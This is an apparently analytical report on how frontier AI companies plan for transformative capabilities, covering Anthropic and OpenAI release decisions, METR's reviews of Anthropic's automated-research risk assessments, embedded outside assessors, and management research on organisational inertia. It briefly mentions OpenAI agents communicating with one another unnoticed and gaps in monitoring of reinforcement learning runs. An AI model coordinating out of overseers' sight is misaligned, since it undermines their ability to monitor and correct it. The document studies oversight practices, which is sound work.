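| Episode | Who decided | Main change | How long it lasted | Clear signs | Partial or probable signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Unclear; research and policy leaders took part | Release in stages | Nearly nine months | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
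| ChatGPT at OpenAI, 2022 | Executives, apparently without the board | None at launch; a consumer business afterwards | Continuing | None at launch | 3, 5 after its success |
| Google's response, 2022–23 | Chief executive, with the founders advising | Faster releases and a merged laboratory | Continuing | 1, 2, 3, 5 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unclear; probably executives | Selected users first | Nine weeks before general release; special access continues | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5 |
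| Astra, 2026 | Unclear; probably the chief executive or a delegate | Slower training, then limits on hacking features | About three weeks for the main slowdown | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Unclear; probably executives at both companies | Restricted findings and earlier replacement of old methods | Continuing | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mathematics, 2026 | Unclear | Outside advice and new ways of publishing | Continuing | 4 | 1 |

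## What insiders and outside reviewers report

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows for certain who decided to hold back Mythos or to slow down Astra. Current and former employees have described how their companies plan, though usually from the viewpoint of one team. A few outside reviewers have worked with internal data, which let them test some of the companies' claims about themselves.

### Roadmaps and side projects

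Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, worked at OpenAI for about a year and published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after he left. When he arrived and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one, though there was by 2025. Researchers started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around whatever looked promising. He remembers three or four prototypes of the coding tool Codex circulating before the company pushed for a launch.

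In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February, its staff were getting good results from internal tools and felt pressure to launch the agent. Two teams merged, and about 17 people built the product in seven weeks. When the team asked for help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two were ready to start the next day.

This way of working suits products, because little is lost when a prototype fails. It is less suited to working out how a capability will affect the world, because nobody on a prototype team has that job. French-Owen saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, though some colleagues did work on the latter. Coding agents have since become one of the main ways AI speeds up AI research, so by his account OpenAI treated a capability that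 matters greatly to its longer-term plans as a product.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also began as one engineer's prototype, in September 2024. Boris Cherny, who built it, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025 that about half the company's engineers were using it within five days of its internal release. Staff then debated whether to sell it or keep it as a competitive advantage. One argument for release was that Anthropic would learn about safety from watching people use it. Staff at least considered the strategic question of who should have the tool, though the case for keeping it was about beating rivals.

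Other side projects at Anthropic had no obvious product goal. In 2025 employees let Claude run a small shop in the San Francisco office, where it gave away stock, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and reduced the shop's net worth from $1,000 to just under $800 in a month. Daniel Freeman, a member of the technical staff, told TIME in *Anthropic Let Claude Run a Shop. Things Got Weird* that the employees wanted to understand what an autonomous economy would look like. This is an inexpensive way to study a capability before it matters, but Freeman did not describe any resulting change of plan.

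Current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that management had made it harder to publish research, including by placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They said the main purpose was to protect Google's competitive position.

French-Owen left on good terms, wrote that he might return, and had helped to launch the product he praises. He may still own equity in OpenAI. He presents the missing roadmap as a sign of a healthy culture, so he had no reason to hide it, but a critic might have described the same habit as a lack of direction. OpenAI was also so secretive that he could not tell people in detail what he was working on. His account is good evidence of how the Codex team worked, but weak evidence about any plans that executives kept to themselves.

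Executives know more but have stronger reasons to be selective in what they say. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave a 60 per cent or higher chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He based this on public information, so readers learned his opinion but none of Anthropic's own evidence. With a share sale approaching, the forecast could be both a warning to the public and a promise to investors. Brockman had a product to promote in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before OpenAI announced Astra and published the day after the announcement.

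### The resignations of 2024

Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a series of posts in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

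Altman replied that he agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman defended the company's record and wrote that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI". Neither side claimed that OpenAI was fully prepared, but they disagreed about how much of its effort the company should put into preparing.

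Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, was less critical when he left that October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he said that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He wanted to work on policy for the whole industry and to publish more freely than he could as an employee. OpenAI said it supported his decision and was grateful for his work.

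Both men have since taken jobs that could affect how they see their old employer. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, and in January 2026 he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Brundage publicly accused OpenAI in March 2025 of rewriting the history of its caution over GPT-2. He now runs an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers, and the case for such audits is stronger if companies cannot be trusted to assess themselves.

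Leike had also just lost an argument about resources, and people who lose arguments tend to remember the other side's reasons poorly. But Fortune's sources later confirmed the complaint that was easiest to check, that his team was short of computing power. Brundage expected his former bosses to accept his main claim. These statements are better evidence than a general complaint about culture, although neither man described a particular meeting or decision in which a plan for future capabilities failed.

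People who leave may also say too little. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former staff from it. Before that, a researcher who left quietly might have been satisfied with the company, or might have stayed quiet to keep the equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His willingness to give up that money is good evidence that he meant it, but he could still have been mistaken.

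### Papers from the Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accuses its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. His case against the company, which went to trial in 2026, made public emails from its first years that were not written for a court.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He thought sharing its research was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." At least some of the founders therefore expected to restrict access eventually, three years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. This makes the staged release look less like an improvised reaction to one surprising model.

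Emails from 2017 show OpenAI's founders arguing over who would control AGI. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under negotiation could give him absolute power over it. The founders were also looking for a way to raise far more money than a charity could. They were planning for a transformative capability years before it existed, but their plans dealt with ownership and finance and contained little about what OpenAI should do if a particular model turned out to be dangerous.

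Both sides chose exhibits that helped their case. OpenAI published the 2016 exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had accepted less openness, and Musk's lawyers selected documents that made OpenAI's leaders look greedy. An email chosen this way may be genuine but unrepresentative of what its author thought that year.

An oath discourages lying, but sworn testimony can still rest on secondhand information. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described the 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved.

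### A survey of sixteen people

Reviewers with inside access can ask for the evidence behind a company's statements. In March 2026 METR began reviewing the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

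The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with how Anthropic asked this question and used the answers:

- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1 per cent.
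- The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. The table containing the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same with the people whose answers were reassuring.
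- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

METR had a more basic objection to Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress might accelerate dramatically long before full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction.

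METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Much of the other evidence was not available in February, so Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer before it had adequate grounds. This matters for planning because a company has to act on what it knows at the time.

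Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that companies without hard constraints can easily fall into motivated reasoning. The survey could have led to motivated reasoning without anyone intending it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

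Anthropic responded cooperatively but was expected to address only two of METR's criticisms, by correcting its account of the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR prepared a second version of its review that dropped those two criticisms but kept its objections to the survey and the argument. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but METR said it wanted to remove such vetoes from future reviews.

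### Measuring the speed of research

Besides better surveys, METR had recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence, such as how the efficiency of its algorithms changes over time. METR later examined such data itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and how much of the change was due to AI.

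Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though the agreed scope left out the most sensitive topics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

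The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, also with wide uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models that informed the 1.9 estimate had finished training between July and October, and that Anthropic had released none of them. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7, so someone relying on the company's releases would have noticed less of the change.

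Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and an individual's output is not the company's. Both figures could be accurate, since AI may speed up only part of a project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, but the other half takes as long as before, the project still needs about 54 per cent of its original time and finishes less than twice as fast.

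METR's figure may be too high because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also soon become outdated if AI takes over more of the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

Readers cannot settle those disagreements, because the published version of a report of about 100 pages omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, however, McCandlish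 is one of the two people who make the main decisions that such evidence might call into question.

METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on the same day, 5 November. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, found the company noticeably less convinced than before.

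METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a more serious criticism than the one in May, because it concerns what Anthropic told the public about its rate of progress. The August statement and METR's November estimate are not directly comparable, because the first compares research with and without AI in August, while the second compares the pace in October with that of earlier years.

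The assessment also contains some evidence of planning. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If so, the company arranged to have the speed-up measured before declaring that it had met its own threshold. Amodei called for a slower industry in September, midway through METR's work. The company's internal figures may have influenced him, but METR's public account doesn't show whether they did or which executives saw them.

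METR also has interests that could affect its findings. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and it could lose both if it displeased them. But it had also recently raised commitments of about $71 million for work that includes tracking AI's ability to improve itself, so alarming results could help to justify its budget. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which surprised Mowshowitz and is mild evidence that they did not set out to find one.

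### Assessors inside the companies

The autumn assessment was a one-time project. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a continuing arrangement in which six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the METR employees can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

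Anthropic can still redact material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This gives METR more freedom than it had in the May review, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document.

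METR is the only organisation with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four organisations may notice more than one would, particularly if their methods differ. But none would examine a question outside every agreed scope, such as how executives divide computing power between safety and products.

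Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised another difference in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with a frontier developer's documents.

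These arrangements let outsiders see some planning, mostly when it involves the people who assess risk. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment, so the assessors may hear about a new capability while the company is still deciding what to do. They may also notice missing precautions. In a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research discovered that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. Tests of a finished model would not have revealed this gap in OpenAI's preparations.

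Executives' discussions are harder for outside assessors to observe. A decision to delay a model may involve lawyers, investors and government officials, and Anthropic can redact anything covered by legal privilege. The published terms don't guarantee the assessors a place in the meeting or a copy of the options that executives rejected. An early test of their access will come in January, when Amodei may extend the delay to Anthropic's training run. The METR team could then report what evidence he had, who disagreed with him, and whether he had decided beforehand how much progress on safety would be enough.

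## What research on organisations predicts and has measured

Even well-placed assessors see only one or two companies for a few months, which is too little to show whether one way of organising usually leads to better planning than another. Management researchers have had more cases to study, having spent decades examining how established firms in industries from disk drives to newspapers respond to new technologies. Their theories offer reasons why capable people in a successful firm may misread a discovery or fail to act on it, though the measurements behind these theories are weaker than the theories' fame suggests.

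### Three ways to miss a change

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) that a firm's structure comes to mirror the product it makes. A maker of ceiling fans might have one team for motors, one for blades and one for controls. Each team learns how to improve its own part and what to ask the others. Such a firm will quickly recognise a better motor, but it may be slow to understand a portable fan, which combines familiar parts in a new way, because no team is responsible for studying how the parts fit together.

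Their evidence came from makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In the 1970s Kasper Instruments was a leading supplier of machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. Canon then introduced a machine that held the mask a tiny distance away. Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it copied theirs. The parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they interacted to keep the gap accurate. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper continued to blame their mistakes, and it left the industry in 1981.

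The theory predicts that if a frontier developer's testers each cover one subject, they will notice a large gain in that subject, but the company will be slow to notice a danger that comes from several abilities or models working together. OpenAI was slow to realise in 2026 that its agents were communicating with one another, which fits the prediction. One episode can't confirm the theory, because busy engineers miss warning signs in companies with many different structures.

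Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen looked at budgets in *Disruptive Technologies* (1995). Managers do well by backing projects that sell, so they favour projects with known customers. In 1985 engineers at the disk-drive maker Seagate had working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more storage. Sales forecasts were low, so executives dropped the project. Each manager's decision was sensible given what Seagate's existing customers wanted. But a new company, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers, and Seagate did not ship its own until 1988.

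An AI developer that works this way will give computing power first to whatever its paying customers ask for, and work that mainly benefits other people will get what is left. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team fits this prediction. Anthropic's free credits for Project Glasswing fit it less well, although they could also lead to paid use.

Robert Burgelman, who studied Intel's move from memory chips to microprocessors, found that a new strategy often begins as work that no executive asked for. An engineer tries something, a middle manager finds it some money, and it does well enough to attract more. Executives then rewrite the official strategy to include what the firm is already doing. Claude Code and Codex both started roughly like this. Burgelman did not regard this pattern as a failure of management, since unplanned projects let a firm try more ideas than its executives could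 think of.

His work suggests that staff will be using a new ability every day before anyone senior has decided what it means for the company, and that the published plan will partly describe a change that has already happened. At Anthropic, the debate over who else should have Claude Code began only after many of the engineers were already using it. The first sign of a transformative capability may therefore be a change in how staff work, rather than a test score or an item on an executive's agenda.

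The remedy depends on why the company ignored a warning. A bigger safety budget won't help much if no team could interpret the warning, and a better mix of specialists won't help much if the company ignored it because customers wanted something else.

### Separate units joined at the top

An ambidextrous organisation runs its established business and a new one in separate units, with different staff, habits and incentives, under a senior team responsible for both. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) uses the example of USA Today, which set up its website in 1995 as an independent unit on a different floor. Print executives saw the website as a competitor and had little incentive to help it, so it ran short of cash and lost talented staff.

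In 2000 the publisher, Tom Curley, put a supporter of closer cooperation in charge of the website and created a television unit. He kept the three operations separate, but their heads met daily to share stories, and executives' bonuses came to depend on growth across all three. He also dismissed 40 per cent of his executive team.

O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation, made by 15 business units in nine industries:

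| Structure | Who did the work | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional | A team inside the firm but outside its normal chain of command | 9 | None |
| Unsupported | An independent unit outside the established organisation | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | A separate unit that answered to the senior team | 15 | More than 90% |

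Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous structure partway through, and seven of them then did much better. Three switched away from it, and two of those did much worse.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these very large differences. We can't learn much about unsupported teams in general from only four of them. O'Reilly and Tushman chose firms that were already trying to improve old products and invent new ones at the same time, so their sample does not represent companies in general. They judged success afterwards, by either commercial results or the practical use of what a team had learned, and people who know how a project ended may remember its organisation as better than it was.

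Causation may also run in the opposite direction, because executives are more likely to give a project its own unit and a place in their meetings when it already looks promising. The eight projects that changed structure don't settle the question, because managers may have reorganised each one when they decided to take it seriously, and the extra money and attention may have produced most of the improvement. In a later study of thirteen organisations, O'Reilly and Tushman acknowledged that research had not yet established how senior managers move resources between old and new work.

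In their results, however, the existing departments did as well as the ambidextrous units when the new product was a direct substitute for the old one. A new frontier model usually replaces the previous one, so this evidence gives a developer little reason to build it in a separate unit.

The study offers weaker support for a separate planning unit. The units in the sample existed to build and sell something new, whereas a unit that studies a model's dangers may have to recommend selling less. Curley's shared bonus suited USA Today because all three operations stood to gain from growth, but it would give a safety unit a reason to approve launches. The website's early troubles are more relevant. Its first head already sat on Curley's executive team but had little support from the other members, so a planner may also need more than a place on the executive team.

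### When fear releases the money

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) examined newspapers' response to the internet and distinguished two kinds of organisational inertia. As summarised in ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, resource rigidity is a failure to change what a firm invests in, while routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those investments.

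The newspapers overcame the first kind of inertia once their managers saw the internet as an imminent threat, and they funded websites that had previously seemed too small to be worthwhile. But the perceived threat made the second kind worse. According to Managing Research Library's *organizational inertia*, a summary of Gilbert's propositions, authority became more centralised and staff experimented less. The newspapers could therefore spend heavily on the internet and still produce little more than an online copy of the printed paper.

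Newspapers that listened to outsiders and ran their online ventures separately from the print business were more likely to see the internet as an opportunity and to build services suited to it. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed a single newspaper organisation more closely and found that one firm could treat the internet as both a threat and an opportunity. The parent company could see enough of a threat to fund the venture, while the venture's staff worked on creating something new. This explanation is detailed but draws on only a few newspapers, and the researchers whose work ESCP describes thought it limited enough to warrant repeating and extending the research in other settings.

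Emergencies at AI companies resemble the first half of Gilbert's account. When Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and OpenAI declared one over Gemini, both companies quickly moved people and money, much of it towards chatbots. Gilbert's findings suggest that after a safety scare, a company will similarly spend more on the safeguards it already uses, such as filters and monitoring, and its executives will make more of the decisions themselves. That may be right in the first week, when somebody has to be able to stop a training run, but it is a poor way to find out what kind of safeguard the next model will need.

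### Testing the theory of disruption

Christensen developed his work with Bower into the theory of disruptive innovation, one of the best-known ideas in business. In the theory, newcomers start with products that appeal only to customers the leading firms neglect. The leaders keep improving their own products beyond what most customers need, which gives the newcomers an opening. King wrote in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) that Christensen and his co-authors never quantitatively tested how well the theory predicts. King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in 2015 by asking experts about the 77 cases in Christensen's first two books.

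| What the theory requires | Share of cases that did not fit |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | About 30% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | Nearly 80% |
| The firms were able to respond but failed to | Almost 40% |
| The newcomer displaced them | Almost 40% |

Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, met all four requirements. In surgery and air travel, for example, improvements never exceeded what mainstream customers wanted. Postal services had no relevant abilities for competing with email, so bad management does not explain why they ignored it.

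Christensen had picked the cases to illustrate his theory, so the sample should have favoured him. The study's weak point is how the cases were judged. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* reports 79 experts (King later gave 82), roughly one per case, so many verdicts must depend on one or two people. They had to decide in hindsight what customers had needed years earlier.

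The journal published replies disputing the study's conclusions, including ones by the business scholar Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere and the lawyer Martin Bienenstock, according to an editor's introduction to the exchange (2016). When the theory failed a test, Christensen tended to object that researchers had oversimplified it. In December 2015 he and two colleagues argued more specifically in Harvard Business Review that disruption is a process and that the newcomer does not have to win. If so, the cases in which established firms survived should not count against the theory.

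This defence helps only a little. Even without the fourth requirement, at most about a fifth of the cases could pass, because nearly 80 per cent fail the second. A theory that doesn't predict who will win is also less useful to a manager who has to choose a response. King and Baatartogtokh recommended using the theory's best parts alongside ordinary strategic analysis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of their article.

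The narrower claim about budgets holds up better, since managers can favour existing customers whether or not a product exceeds those customers' needs. King also objects to Christensen's view that an established firm should always fight newcomers for market share, and advises managers to work out first what winning would be worth. An AI developer that redirects its staff every time a rival demonstrates something new is making the mistake King describes, even if its speed looks like good planning.

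### What planning itself is worth

Organisations that plan tend to perform better than those that don't. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.27. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so planning statistically accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in performance.

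The link between planning and performance was strongest when planning was formal, meaning that the organisation analysed its situation and wrote down goals, and when performance was measured as success in reaching those goals. It was much weaker when performance was measured as efficiency. Involving more people in the planning did not strengthen the link. If anything, participation was more weakly linked to performance than formality was.

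Planning may not have caused even this much. Successful organisations can afford planners, and competent managers probably plan better and also get better results for other reasons. Most of the studies also took all their data from a single source, typically a survey in which the same managers described their planning and their performance. Someone who is proud of the organisation will tend to rate both highly. Studies with several sources found correlations about 0.16 lower, other things being equal. Journals may also have preferred to publish positive results. One statistical test found signs of this and another did not. George and colleagues recommend strategic planning to managers but also call for experiments and before-and-after comparisons that could establish its effect.

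Other reviews have reached similar results. Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and performance, and extensive measurement problems. Maik Hamann, Oliver Halw and Thomas Guenther analysed 183 samples and also found a positive link, which was stable over time but stronger for manufacturers than for other firms, according to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023). The individual studies vary so much that *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* calls their findings mixed and inconsistent.

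Corporate foresight, the systematic search for changes that could affect a firm, is closer to what an AI developer needs. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European firms in 2008 and looked up their financial results for 2015. They scored each firm from 1 to 4 on how much foresight its industry required and how much the firm practised. The practice score was the lowest of three ratings, for how well the firm noticed changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. An AI company with excellent forecasters would therefore score low on practice if it did not usually act on their forecasts.

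Rohrbeck and Kum called a firm "vigilant" if its foresight practice matched its need, and only 36 per cent of the 83 firms qualified. In 2015 the vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16 per cent, against 12 per cent overall. Their market value had grown by 75 per cent in seven years, against an average of 25 per cent. Firms that practised more foresight than they needed had the worst change in market value, a fall of 6 per cent. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that these firms may lack persistence or carry out new plans poorly.

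The seven-year gap reduces the problem of reverse causation, because profits made in 2015 can't have paid for foresight in 2008. Rohrbeck and Kum also found that the most profitable firms in 2008 were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. This counts against the explanation that vigilant firms were simply better run, since they should then already have been more profitable in 2008.

This answers one objection, but if the vigilant firms started lower, part of their rise would have happened anyway. Firms tend to recover somewhat after a poor year and slip back after an exceptional one, whatever planning they do. The year 2008 was also an odd starting point, because a financial crisis had disrupted profits and share prices.

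Rohrbeck and Kum's samples were also small, with profit data for 70 firms and market values for only 42. In the test that tracked firms' positions within their industries, the vigilant group contained about 20 firms, since one firm made up 5 per cent of it. They counted a difference as significant if it exceeded 15 per cent, without calculating how easily it could have arisen by chance, and they did not control for research spending, past performance or ownership. The results are encouraging for foresight, but they don't justify promising a company that it will earn four extra percentage points.

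This research measures success mainly from the organisation's own point of view, which limits its use for studying AI developers more than the size of its samples does. A developer that foresaw a model would be dangerous and sold it before regulators reacted could be rated excellent at planning.

### Playing at running an AI company

Role-playing exercises let researchers watch people make decisions that no company has yet faced. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, most with two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent.

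Each turn represents two years. A team devises up to two actions, such as poaching a rival's researchers or signing a treaty, and divides its research effort among possible projects. It can keep its actions or its research secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator then decides what happens. A dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI in the game is safe.

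When research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. Their players spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but either left their own safety work until very late or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew a good deal about the risks.

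Teams sometimes agreed to stop earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The difference suggests that a company should decide in advance when it will stop, because people find it much harder to give up a system once they have it and a rival is close behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the earlier pauses may have been less realistic than the rest of the play.

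The games don't show that real companies never delay, because the players had victory conditions to meet in a game that was about to end, and nobody would suffer if they were reckless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work on new models for safety or security reasons. Those slowdowns lasted weeks and did not involve anything like the most powerful AI in the game, so they show that the pattern has exceptions but don't refute it.

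The way Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected their evidence is another reason not to treat it as frequencies. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and later wrote up what they remembered, with help from a colleague who had not run any sessions. They filled in the standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also exchanged lessons over the years, so their impressions are not independent. Only four sessions were for AI companies, and most players were young, educated people in Europe or North America, many of them already interested in AI risk.

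A game can still reveal a possibility that a plan has overlooked. Players often found near the end that a rival had stolen their model or research secrets, which made years of careful work irrelevant. A developer can ask how it would respond to such a theft without knowing how likely it is. Its executives might also learn something about themselves from having to decide in front of colleagues whether to delay, with a competitor one turn away.

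### Where AI developers are different

Most of the classic cases concern a firm with a profitable product and a technology that threatens it from outside. Google came close in 2022, with a lucrative search business and a chatbot it was reluctant to release. But frontier developers mostly build the disruptive technology themselves, and their customers are eager to have it. Seagate's executives dropped the small drive because their main customers did not want it, a problem no developer has had with an AI system that writes software.

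The theory about budgets therefore predicts a different failure in AI. Developers will give the new capability plenty of money and computing power but give too little to the work of limiting it, because few customers pay for a model to do less. Automated AI research is an extreme case, since the developer is its own first customer and gains from every improvement. A company in that position is likely to see the commercial value at once and be slow to examine the other consequences.

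Henderson and Clark's mechanism may be weaker in these companies than it was at Kasper, because it depends on habits that form around a stable product, and frontier developers change their products and organisation charts every few months. But frequent reorganisation can also break up the informal contacts through which a biologist and a security tester might have shared findings. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

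AI developers also move faster than the organisations in these studies. Rohrbeck and Kum measured firms' profits seven years after assessing their foresight, and the newspapers had several years to try out websites. An AI company may train two or three generations of models in the time a newspaper took to reorganise. It may not be able to learn slowly from failed experiments, as the management literature mostly assumes organisations can.

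Burgelman's account probably applies best to AI developers, because it concerns how ideas move through a firm and doesn't require an outside threat or a reluctant customer. It is also the easiest to check, because the METR staff now working inside Anthropic could compare when employees began to rely on a new ability with when executives first discussed what it meant for the company's plans.

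## How earlier companies handled new technologies

Burgelman's best-known case is Intel, which gave up its original business, memory chips, and became the leading maker of microprocessors. Management teachers also often cite Kodak and Polaroid, which lost their businesses to digital photography; Xerox, whose laboratory developed much of personal computing; and Shell, whose planners imagined an oil crisis before one happened. Historians and former insiders dispute the popular version of each story, usually because people in the company knew or did more than that version suggests.

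### Intel changed its factories first

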